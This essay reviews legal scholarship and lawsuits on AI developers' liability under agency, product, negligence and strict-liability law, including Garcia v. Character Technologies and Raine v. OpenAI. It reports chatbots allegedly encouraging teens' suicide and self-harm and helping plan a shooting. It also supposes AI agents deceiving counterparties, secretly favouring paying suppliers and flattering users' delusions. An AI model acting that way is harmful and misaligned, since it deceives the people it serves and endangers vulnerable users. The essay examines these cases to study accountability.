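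Chang separates agents from toolmakers by "decisional weight", or how far the supplier's output determines the result. A searchable database of candidates has none, while a system that rejects applicants before anyone reads their files has a great deal. Systems such as HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, are harder to classify because they make recommendations for recruiters to review. Chang would treat the supplier as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule those recommendations. In January 2026, plaintiffs suing Eightfold, another recruitment-software company, relied on consumer-reporting laws instead of agency. Chang places Eightfold lower on this scale because its system only makes recommendations.

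This test makes the supplier's status depend on how its customers use the tool. Suppose two employers buy the same tool for ranking job applicants. Recruiters at the first read every application, while recruiters at the second interview the top ten applicants and ignore the rest. The supplier would be the second employer's agent but not the first's, although it did the same work for both. That may seem unfair to the supplier, but it gives the supplier a reason to find out how customers use its rankings and to make the rankings easy to overrule.

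California adopted a similar test in October 2025. Its regulations define an agent as anyone acting on an employer's behalf to exercise a function that employers traditionally exercise, including through an automated decision system. This gives the theory a firmer basis in California law. Chang takes the agreement between Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence that the theory is sound, though support from the plaintiff's own lawyers proves little.

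### A supplier that never knew the task

Workday sells software for hiring, but a developer that rents out a general-purpose model may never learn that a customer uses it to rank job applicants. It is unclear how Lin's reasoning applies to such a developer. Unlike a spreadsheet, the model takes part in the decision, so the developer looks like an agent if only the delegated function matters. But under the *Restatement*, an agent must agree to act for the principal. The developer has agreed to return text, not to choose anyone's staff, and its terms might forbid using the model for hiring.

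Chang's discussion of *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia, also favours the developer. A journalist asked ChatGPT a question and realised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false. The court ruled for OpenAI. Chang reasons that the journalist remained the decision-maker because he chose the prompt and judged the answer. An employer that lets a model reject applicants without anyone reading their applications has delegated much more of the decision.

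An integrator that turns the model into a recruitment product resembles Workday more closely than the model's developer does, because the integrator has agreed to do part of the employer's hiring. The developer might also be an agent if it had advertised the model for recruitment or helped to configure it for that purpose. Otherwise, Lin's reasoning probably applies only to the integrator.

The developer may still be the company best able to find the fault. Suppose a model advances 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones. An employer with 50 applicants in each group would expect to advance 15 and 12, a gap that chance could easily produce. A developer that tested the model on 50,000 applications from each group would expect 15,000 and 12,000, and would almost certainly notice the problem. But if the developer's liability depends on whether it knows what task the model is used for,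 it has a reason not to ask what its customers are doing.

A supplier that tests for bias may not have to disclose the results. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. The privilege makes testing less risky for suppliers, which may encourage them to do more of it, but also makes it harder for applicants to prove what a supplier knew.

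### When the customer pays for its contractor

In tort law, the supplier's status also affects whether its customer is liable for the supplier's wrongs. Most AI suppliers use their own staff and methods and serve many customers, so they would usually count as independent contractors, like an electrician who fixes a shop's lights, rather than employees, like the shop's clerk. A business normally isn't liable for an independent contractor's torts. If the integrator in the lamp case tested the purchasing agent carelessly, the retailer would not normally be vicariously liable, but it could still be liable for its own carelessness or for statements that a court attributed to it.

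A contractor can also be a legal agent. A house seller may be liable if an estate agent lies to a buyer about the house, because the estate agent appears to speak for the seller. The seller is not usually liable if the estate agent runs someone over on the way to a viewing. Calling an AI supplier an agent therefore does not make its customer liable for everything the supplier does.

Some duties, called non-delegable, remain with the customer no matter who does the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a motorist's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. The motorist had not been careless, but the California Supreme Court held that she could not delegate her duty to maintain the brakes to the mechanic. English law imposes a similar duty toward some people in another's care. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could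 be liable for contractors' negligence in running a pupil's school swimming lesson.

In many American states, a shop's duty to keep its premises safe for customers is also non-delegable. A shop that hired a contractor to run its lifts with an AI system could therefore be liable if the contractor's carelessness injured a customer, even if the shop had chosen the contractor carefully. Most non-delegable duties protect people from physical injury, so they would probably not help the lamp supplier.

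A non-delegable duty keeps a deployer liable for its supplier's negligence, which gives the deployer a reason to check the supplier's work. It also makes a supplier with little money less attractive, because the deployer would have to treat any damages the supplier couldn't pay as part of the price of using that supplier. But the victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless, so the deployer would owe nothing under this rule if the developer took reasonable care and the system failed anyway.

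### Shadow principals

A developer can influence an AI agent that works for someone else. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025) calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals". She argues that their influence is persistent and extensive but incomplete, and that users can't easily see it. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) applies the term to platforms and advertisers as well as developers. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) contrasts the many companies that shape an AI agent's behaviour with the two parties in an ordinary agency relationship.

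Suppose the retailer's AI purchasing agent favours suppliers that pay its developer a commission. A human buyer who took secret payments would breach a duty of loyalty to the retailer. The software owes no such duty, and the developer may have promised only access to a model. Lee concludes that agency law can't currently deal adequately with the developer's role, but she would adapt its tools rather than abandon them.

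Her argument is better at explaining why the retailer does not have sole control than at deciding who should compensate an outsider. If a court treated the developer as another principal because of its influence, a developer that constantly corrected and restricted its model would be more exposed to liability than one that let customers use the model as they wished.

### What franchisors risk by keeping control

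Franchisors have long faced this problem. A franchisor licenses its brand and methods to independent businesses, and needs some control over them because one dirty restaurant can damage the whole brand. But that control can make the franchisor liable for its franchisees' torts.

In *Miller v. McDonald's* (1997), a customer at a franchised restaurant in Oregon bit into a sapphire in a Big Mac. McDonald's did not run the restaurant, but it set detailed rules for handling food and sent inspectors to check compliance. The Oregon Court of Appeals held that a jury could find this was enough control to make McDonald's liable.

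Other courts have required control over the specific activity that caused the harm. In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen* (2004), a worker at a franchised Arby's in Wisconsin left without permission and shot two people. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Arby's was not vicariously liable for the franchisee's alleged failure to supervise him, because ordinary quality and operating standards did not give Arby's control over that supervision. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court also refused to hold Domino's liable for alleged sexual harassment by a franchisee's supervisor, because Domino's had detailed operating standards but did not control how the franchisee hired, supervised and disciplined its staff.

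A developer that hosts a model has similar powers over its customers. If courts asked only how much control it had in general, its usage rules and monitoring might make it liable for almost anything those customers did. Under the Wisconsin test, looking for requests about weapons would not make a developer liable for a customer's biased hiring. But if the developer looked for fraud and missed some, a victim could argue that it controlled that part of the customer's conduct. A developer that never looked for fraud would have a better defence. The narrower test therefore reduces the liability risk that monitoring creates, but not for the particular harm the developer is trying to prevent.

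The developer can go further and publish the weights. Chang argues that no agency relationship arises when an employer runs a downloaded model itself, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer. Ramakrishnan lists limited scope as one of the problems with vicarious liability, and released weights are an example. When a stranger runs a copy of the model on their own computer, it doesn't act for the developer, who gives it no instructions and earns no fee for its work.

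This is hard to fault as a statement of agency law, but it means that a developer can reduce its liability by giving up the means to detect misuse and correct the model. Developers have many other reasons to publish or withhold weights, so the effect on their decisions may be small. They may also be liable on other grounds, such as negligence in deciding to publish.

### Remedies for the penalty on monitoring

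Suppose the customers of a hosted model cause $20 million of harm a year. The developer could reduce the harm to $12 million by spending $2 million on monitoring, so the total cost would fall from $20 million to $14 million. The table shows what the developer would pay under four possible rules if prices and customers' precautions stayed the same.

| When the developer is liable | Cost if it monitors | Cost if it does not |
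|---|---|---|
| For all remaining harm, but only if it monitors | $14m | $0 |
| Never | $2m | $0 |
| For all remaining harm, whether or not it monitors | $14m | $20m |
| Only for harm that reasonable monitoring would have prevented | $2m | $8m |

Under the first rule, an extreme version of the control test, the developer would not monitor. Exempting the developer from liability makes monitoring much cheaper but still gives the developer no financial reason to do it. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally exempts online services from liability for what their users post, whether or not they moderate it. A similar exemption for AI developers would protect those that ignored obvious fraud as well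 as careful ones.

The third and fourth rules make monitoring worthwhile, but only the third also holds the developer liable for harm that monitoring can't prevent. A developer that has published its weights can't monitor their use, so it could escape liability under the fourth rule unless courts also considered whether publishing them was reasonable. The third rule could cover published weights directly, but the developer would then owe damages for harm done by copies it could neither monitor nor charge for. It might stop publishing weights, which would hinder outside safety research.

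A legislature could instead require developers of hosted models to monitor for specified harms, and tell courts to ignore that monitoring when deciding whether a developer controls its customers. Employment law offers a partial precedent. In *SIDA of Hawaii v. NLRB* (1975), a federal appeals court did not treat government rules for taxi drivers as evidence that the drivers' association controlled them.

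Ramakrishnan's broader reason for regulating developers before harm occurs is that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He would give the government or credibly neutral experts the power to make sure that they do both. Those checks could continue for as long as customers used a hosted model, but checks on a model with published weights would have to come before release, while the developer could still fix it or decide not to publish it.

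## Treating an AI model as a product or a component

Under agency law, a developer's liability depends on its relationship with its customers, while under product liability law it depends on what the developer sold. A company that sells a defective product is liable to the people the product injures, including those who never dealt with the company.

American courts reached this rule in stages. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a man sue Buick over a collapsed wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer, but he still had to prove that Buick had been careless. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held a manufacturer strictly liable to a man injured by a power tool his wife had given him. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the same court extended strict liability to injured bystanders.

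The customer who went to hospital after a hardware shop's chatbot called two cleaning products safe to mix could therefore sue the model's developer without a contract with it. The customer would have to show that the model was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The integrator could be liable too, because the rule covers every business that sells or commercially distributes a defective product.

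### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a *manufacturing defect* when it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with a hairline crack does, however careful the maker was. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so such defects should be rare, though a corrupted file or a server fault that garbles answers might qualify. If every copy tends to give the same dangerous answer, the fault looks more like a design defect, although a claimant could argue that any dangerous answer departs from what the developer intended.

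A *design defect* affects every copy. Courts use two main tests, and California uses both. Under the *risk-utility test*, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. According to the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the claimant must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have been. In many other states, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design.

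Suppose people ask a model ten million questions a year about household chemicals, and its answers cause ten injuries that cost $50,000 each. A filter that checks the answers would cost $200,000 a year and prevent eight of the injuries, saving $400,000. It would also block 100,000 harmless questions. If each blocked question costs the user $1 in inconvenience, the filter's full cost is $300,000. That is less than it saves, so the model is defective without it under the risk-utility test. If the filter blocked 500,000 harmless questions, its full cost would be $700,000, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. The test applies the Hand formula with lost usefulness added to the burden, which is why Ramakrishnan considers it close to negligence.

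The *consumer-expectations test* is stricter. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or foreseeable way. The developer can't defend itself by showing that a safer design would have cost too much. The hardware shop's customer would have a good case, since an ordinary consumer wouldn't expect the shop's assistant to recommend a mixture that gives off toxic fumes.

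Expectations are less clear when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot to interpret a blood test, because most users have heard that chatbots make mistakes. California courts reserve the consumer expectations test for cases where people know from everyday use how safe a product should be. A developer might also find it cheaper to lower expectations by telling everyone that its model is unreliable than to improve the model.

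A product has a *warning defect* when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk. A line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes doesn't warn the shop's customer about fumes. The developer may not control what appears on the shop's website, so a more specific warning from the developer might reach only the integrator.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

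These tests apply only if the model is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things can qualify if their distribution and use are similar, but services can't.

Courts have usually refused to treat ideas and words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be more like a chart. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms resembles a book because it answers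 in prose, and a chart because users rely on it for a technical task.

Courts have recently disagreed about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 decision in which a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California examined social media platforms feature by feature and found that some features could support product liability claims. The same year, a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products, but she let negligence claims against the companies continue.

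There are good reasons to treat a widely sold model as a product. The developer supplies the same model to many people who can't inspect it, and can spread the cost of injuries across its prices. But a hosted model is more like a continuing service, because the user receives only answers while the developer keeps running and changing the system.

If product status depended on how a model is delivered, downloaded weights would be products and hosted models would not. A developer that hosts its model would then face less liability, even though it has more power to correct the model. Requiring a commercial sale has nearly the opposite effect. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that publishes weights without a commercial motive almost certainly falls outside product liability, although one that gives them away to promote another part of its business may not.

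Legislators can settle directly whether AI is a product. A new EU directive expressly covers software, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the proposed AI LEAD Act in the US Congress would define AI systems as products.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters, in April 2023, when he was 14. He became withdrawn, and his parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the app's characters.

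His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service. In May 2025 she let most of it continue. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks, no way to report problems, and characters that behaved like real people.

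Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places the ruling in a wider trend of courts examining how software is designed instead of exempting it as a category. But design is hard to separate from expression in a language model, because its design consists largely of tendencies to produce certain words. For example, one defect Garcia listed was that the characters imitated stuttering and hesitation, which is also a feature of the text they produced. The hardware shop's customer would face the same difficulty, because a complaint about the wrong answer is about content. A careful lawyer would therefore complain about the missing safety filter instead.

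Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

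### When a component supplier is liable

A developer often supplies a model that another company builds into a finished product. Under Section 5 of the *Restatement*, a component supplier is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

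The official comments explain the limits of the rule. A supplier of a sound component should not have to scrutinise a product it played no part in developing, because the company that designs the finished product already has that job. A supplier that only builds a part to its buyer's specifications does not substantially participate in the integration. Under another comment, basic raw materials such as sand can't have a design defect.

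Suppose the integrator fine-tuned a base model on sales conversations to make the hardware shop's chatbot. If the base model already generated the answer that the two cleaning products were safe to mix, and fine-tuning didn't change that answer, the component was arguably defective. The developer might compare its model to sand, a general material that becomes dangerous only in someone else's product. That comparison is plausible if the developer trained the model only to continue text and sells it as unfinished, but much weaker if the developer trained it to answer questions and advertises it as an assistant.

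Now suppose the base model would have warned about the fumes, but the fine-tuning pushed it so strongly toward recommending products that it stopped giving warnings. The component was sound when the integrator received it, so the developer would be liable only if it had substantially participated in the integration. It might have done so if its engineers had chosen the training examples or rewritten the system prompt.

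This gives a developer a reason to avoid working closely with integrators. Engineers who help an integrator test its chatbot may prevent injuries, but their help is also evidence of participation. A developer that provides only access to the model and a manual is safer from this part of the rule. Monitoring creates the same problem under agency law, but under this rule the developer always remains liable for defects in the model itself.

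### Fine-tuning as a substantial modification

A related defence protects manufacturers when someone else changes the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for injuries caused by the buyer's substantial modification of a safe machine. Courts in some other states would hold the manufacturer liable if it should have foreseen the change.

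A developer could invoke *Robinson* when an integrator fine-tunes a model and removes its refusals. The developer would have to show that the fine-tuning caused the injury, since an integrator's change to the model's tone, for example, would not excuse a fault the model already had. An exception might also apply. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a worker's claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard go forward, because the manufacturer may have deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service, knowing that a small amount can remove safeguards, is in a similar position to that manufacturer.

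A manufacturer can still have a duty to warn when the modification defence defeats a design claim. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and the court held that the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn of the danger. A developer might likewise have to tell integrators that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and that they should repeat safety tests afterwards.

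The defence is also weaker when the developer hosts the model. The manufacturer in *Robinson* no longer had the machine, but a model that customers fine-tune through an API stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can rerun its safety tests on the modified version and refuse to serve it. A court could reasonably expect more of that developer than of one whose model others run on their own computers.

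### Google as an alleged component supplier

Garcia's claim against Google tested the component rule on unusual facts. Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. According to the complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA for safety reasons but encouraged them to keep developing the technology. They left in 2021 to start their company. Google later supplied it with cloud computing, and in August 2024 licensed its model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

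Google argued that none of its own technology was in the app. Conway agreed that using techniques Google had made public would not make Google a component supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google's computing services had been necessary to build and run the app. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the component claim to proceed.

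The allegation about the model fits Section 5 much better than the one about computing. Chips and servers may be essential to a chatbot even if their supplier has no influence over how it behaves. Conway herself cited an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker and still had not substantially participated in integrating them. If supplying specialised computing were enough, cloud companies would face claims over faults they had no practical way to find.

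She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia's evidence of this included research by Google employees into the dangers of its models. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company had no part in making or running the app or any of its components. Garcia's lawyer called the component ruling historic.

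The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had supplied part of it, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so her decision shows only that such a claim can get past the first stage. Getting that far can still help a family if the app's maker can't pay.

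### Raine v. OpenAI and later cases

The component question does not arise when the developer sells its own chatbot. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The law firm Tyson & Mendes reports that he began using ChatGPT as a study aid, and that his parents allege it later encouraged his self-harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that their strict liability claim uses the consumer-expectations test.

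OpenAI replied that it had tested the model, GPT-4o, thoroughly before release, including for mental health risks to users, and that the model had passed. It also alleged that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness. Evidence of testing helps OpenAI more against the Raines' negligence claim than against their product claim, because a model can pass all its developer's tests and still be less safe than an ordinary customer expects.

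The case is now one of twelve suits against OpenAI that a San Francisco court ordered coordinated in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion that led to the order. The motion discussed eight of the suits, five of which concerned deaths. Three of the five people who died were adults, so age checks, one of the features missing in *Garcia*, would not have protected them.

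The San Francisco judge will probably have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The earlier California ruling that social media platforms are not products helps OpenAI, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other trial judges. As of 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), the families suing OpenAI were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

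Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen new suits against the company in two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, an accusation they can pursue without proving a product defect. Four of the private suits are in San Francisco, where the plaintiffs' lawyers expect them to join the coordinated cases. In a separate suit, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medication that controlled her seizures.

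In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He decided only that the state cases did not justify stopping the federal one, and did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product.

### Sharkey's case for product liability

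Ramakrishnan describes the law professor Catherine Sharkey as probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey argues that claimants can support a product claim with evidence of a developer's choices, such as how it cleaned its training data and tested its models. A developer that skipped an obvious test would then have to explain why to a jury.

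Older product cases support her. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test their products, so they could not use ignorance as an excuse. That principle suits AI models well, because a developer can't learn how a model behaves just by reading its weights.

Sharkey's model is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices, some of which keep changing as they process new data. As UIC Law Library summarises it, regulators would set safety standards before release, and monitoring and liability would deal with problems that appear later. Lawsuits could also reveal risks that regulators had missed, which would help them improve the standards. Pre-release standards of this kind are largely missing for general-purpose AI models, so safety would have to depend more on liability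 than it does for medical devices.

Liability can also discourage testing. Suppose a model has a fault that will cause $10 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the fault and let the developer halve the harm, for a net saving of $4 million. But the test report would prove that the developer knew about the remaining danger. If a jury therefore added more than $4 million in punitive damages, which punish reckless or malicious conduct, the developer would have been better off not testing.

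Ramakrishnan thinks this effect may be especially strong for AI developers, because regulators in other industries demand test results. He accepts that a developer can also use its testing to show it took care. A jury should have little reason to punish a company that found a fault and did what it reasonably could about it. The danger is greater for a company that expects to find faults it can't fix or doesn't want to delay a release to fix.

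### Failures outside the model's design

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that design-defect law focuses a jury on the finished product, when the developer's mistake may lie in how it tested the model or controlled access to it. He accepts that the law fits some failures well. For example, if a system prompt tells a model to put great weight on pleasing the user, and the model then endorses a user's delusions, the claimant can point to the prompt as a bad design choice.

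Other tendencies emerge from training without anyone choosing them. The claimant's real complaint may be that the developer failed to discover such a tendency, and Ramakrishnan thinks that asking jurors about "an alternative design" would confuse them. This problem is probably manageable, because the alternative design could be the same model after more safety training, and a claimant could often point to a later version without the fault.

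Access and monitoring are harder to describe as design. Suppose a developer's reviewers check for suspicious use of a model and overlook a customer who is planning a cyberattack. The failure is in the staffing or training of the review team, and the model may be as safe as anyone could make it. Similarly, if the developer gives a powerful but useful model to a customer who is plainly unfit to use it safely, the failure is in the decision to give that customer access.

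Replacing the reviewers with software may not help the claimant. Ramakrishnan imagines a separate model that monitors everything the developer's other models produce but never interacts with them. The developer has not sold that model to anyone, so a court may not regard it as part of the product. Whether product liability applies would then depend on how the developer arranged its software, which has little to do with how careful the developer was.

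Product liability does not ordinarily cover dangerous conduct that involves no sale. For example, a thief might steal weights that the developer stored carelessly, or a developer might use an unreleased model as its own sales agent and injure a member of the public. Extending product liability to these cases could also impose it on people who should not be liable, such as a hobbyist who puts a freely published model into an app, because the law generally holds everyone in the chain of distribution liable.

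Claimants can usually also bring a negligence claim, which would cover many of these gaps. Ramakrishnan worries that jurors who hear both claims will judge the developer's care by whether its product was defective. He cites *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), in which a California court held that the company could not have designed a vehicle negligently if the design was not defective. That reasoning is sound for a negligent design claim, but it should not defeat a claim about careless reviewers or stolen weights. A judge may have to make this distinction clear to the jury.

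### Bystanders and consumer expectations

Ramakrishnan's other objection is that the consumer-expectations test measures safety by what the buyer expects, even though bystanders have been able to sue since *Elmore*. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser that the bomber had allegedly used. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected their product claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

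A widow has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack in which her husband died. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Someone who asks a model to help plan an attack may get exactly what he expects, and a court that applied the reasoning of *Gaines-Tabb* would disregard the victim's expectations of safety.

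The interests of users and strangers often conflict. Training a model to refuse questions that could help someone start a pandemic also makes it less useful to the honest biologists who use it. A risk-utility test can count the harm to strangers in full, so this objection applies mainly to the consumer-expectations test. But Ramakrishnan warns that reasoning about consumers tends to spread into the risk-utility test too, and he sees signs of it in negligence cases over guns.

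### Which safety measures pay off

Product liability gives a developer good reason to spend money on safeguards that a claimant could describe as part of the product, such as refusal training, output filters, age checks and specific warnings. It also gives the developer reason to run tests that reveal faults it can fix before release. A developer that supplies integrators benefits most from working on faults that will survive fine-tuning, because it remains liable for them no matter how small its role in the finished product.

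The incentive is much weaker for human monitoring, screening customers, securing weights and helping integrators. Suppose a hosted model causes $20 million of injuries a year. A filter that costs $3 million would prevent $8 million of them, and a review team that costs $2 million would prevent another $6 million. Under the risk-utility test, a developer with the filter has a sound design and owes nothing for the remaining $12 million. The test gives it no reason to hire the reviewers, although the injuries they would prevent amount to three times their cost.

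The consumer-expectations test could change that calculation if the remaining injuries were to users who had reasonably expected the model to be safer. The developer would then owe the whole $12 million, and hiring the reviewers would save it $4 million. But the test would give the developer little reason to hire reviewers whose main job was to stop criminals from using the model against strangers. Those strangers would need a negligence claim, in which a jury could consider whether a careful developer would have employed the reviewers.

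## Negligence and strict liability of the developer

A developer may escape product liability because it sold nothing or because its mistake was not in the product's design. Negligence and strict liability concern the developer's own conduct, so neither depends on a sale or a defect. Ramakrishnan defends negligence but would reform it in two ways. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced systems, with punitive damages for risks that ordinary damages don't cover.

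### Testing, monitoring and release

In a negligence case, a jury can consider everything a developer did with a model, from testing it to deciding who could use it. Ramakrishnan argues that jurors need to judge these choices together because each affects how much care the others require. Suppose a developer uses software to flag suspicious customers and has employees review the flagged accounts. Reviewing only those accounts may be enough if the software catches 95% of dangerous customers, but if it catches 40%, a careful developer might also have people check a sample of the other accounts, or offer the model to fewer customers.

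Negligence also covers dangerous things that nobody sold. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the 2001 anthrax attacks, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. A developer could have a similar duty to protect the weights of a powerful model, and could breach it by storing them carelessly or by giving a copy to an outside testing firm without checking whether the firm is trustworthy.

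Jurors still need to know what a careful developer does, and the AI industry has few settled practices. Taking the same precautions as competitors is not always enough to avoid liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Most tugs had no such radio, but Judge Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues on similar grounds that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework published by the US standards agency NIST, may carry legal weight.

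### A duty to prevent serious wrongs

A developer is liable for negligence only if it owed the victim a duty of care, and it generally owes none to a stranger who loses only money. Ramakrishnan's first proposed reform would fill part of this gap by requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release an AI agent whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Courts could also base the duty on clear public expectations of safety.

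This would help the lamp supplier. A human buyer who told the same lie as the purchasing agent would commit fraud, so the developer would have a duty to guard against such conduct. The supplier would still have to prove that the developer was careless, for example by showing that it never tested how the model negotiates. But an investor who lost money because a chatbot misread a company's accounts would probably still have no claim against the developer, since misreading accounts is neither a crime nor an intentional tort.

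The reform keeps a useful part of the comparison with an employee, since a court would still compare the model with a person, but only to decide whether the developer had a duty. The developer would pay only if it had itself been careless, so a court would weigh its identity checks and human reviewers as much as its refusal training.

### The malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan's second reform deals with the cost of proving carelessness. Courts already accept that some accidents are evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The passer-by did not have to show what the staff had done wrong, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone is careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

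Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the same reasoning would apply when a model clearly malfunctions. Parents whose child died after a chatbot encouraged suicide would have to prove what the chatbot wrote and that it contributed to the death. The jury could then find the developer careless without expert evidence about training or testing. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects most such families to find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the search costs money and lowers the settlement they can expect. Lior similarly says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data.

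A malfunction could mean conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort, conduct that violates clear public expectations of safety, or conduct that the developer specifically intended to prevent. The last definition may be the easiest to apply, because some developers publish detailed descriptions of how their models should behave. It could also encourage developers to publish vaguer descriptions, although Ramakrishnan would also count conduct that a careful developer should have intended to prevent.

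The rule would apply only to malfunctions, such as a medical chatbot inventing a plainly false fact. If the chatbot instead suggested a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, the patient would need other evidence of carelessness.

Weil points out that it can also be hard to prove that a skipped safety test would have prevented the injury, because nobody can trace how the model produced its answer. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, wrote that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, that is enough to support a finding that the carelessness caused it.

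### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The law imposes strict liability for such *abnormally dangerous* activities because they are uncommon and create large risks for others even when everyone is careful. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he argues that advanced AI also puts people at risk who have no dealings with the developer.

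His main criticism of negligence is that a model may fail even if the developer took every available precaution. If current science can't predict or prevent the model's behaviour, a court can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken, so the victim recovers nothing. Strict liability would let the victim recover without proving that the developer was careless.

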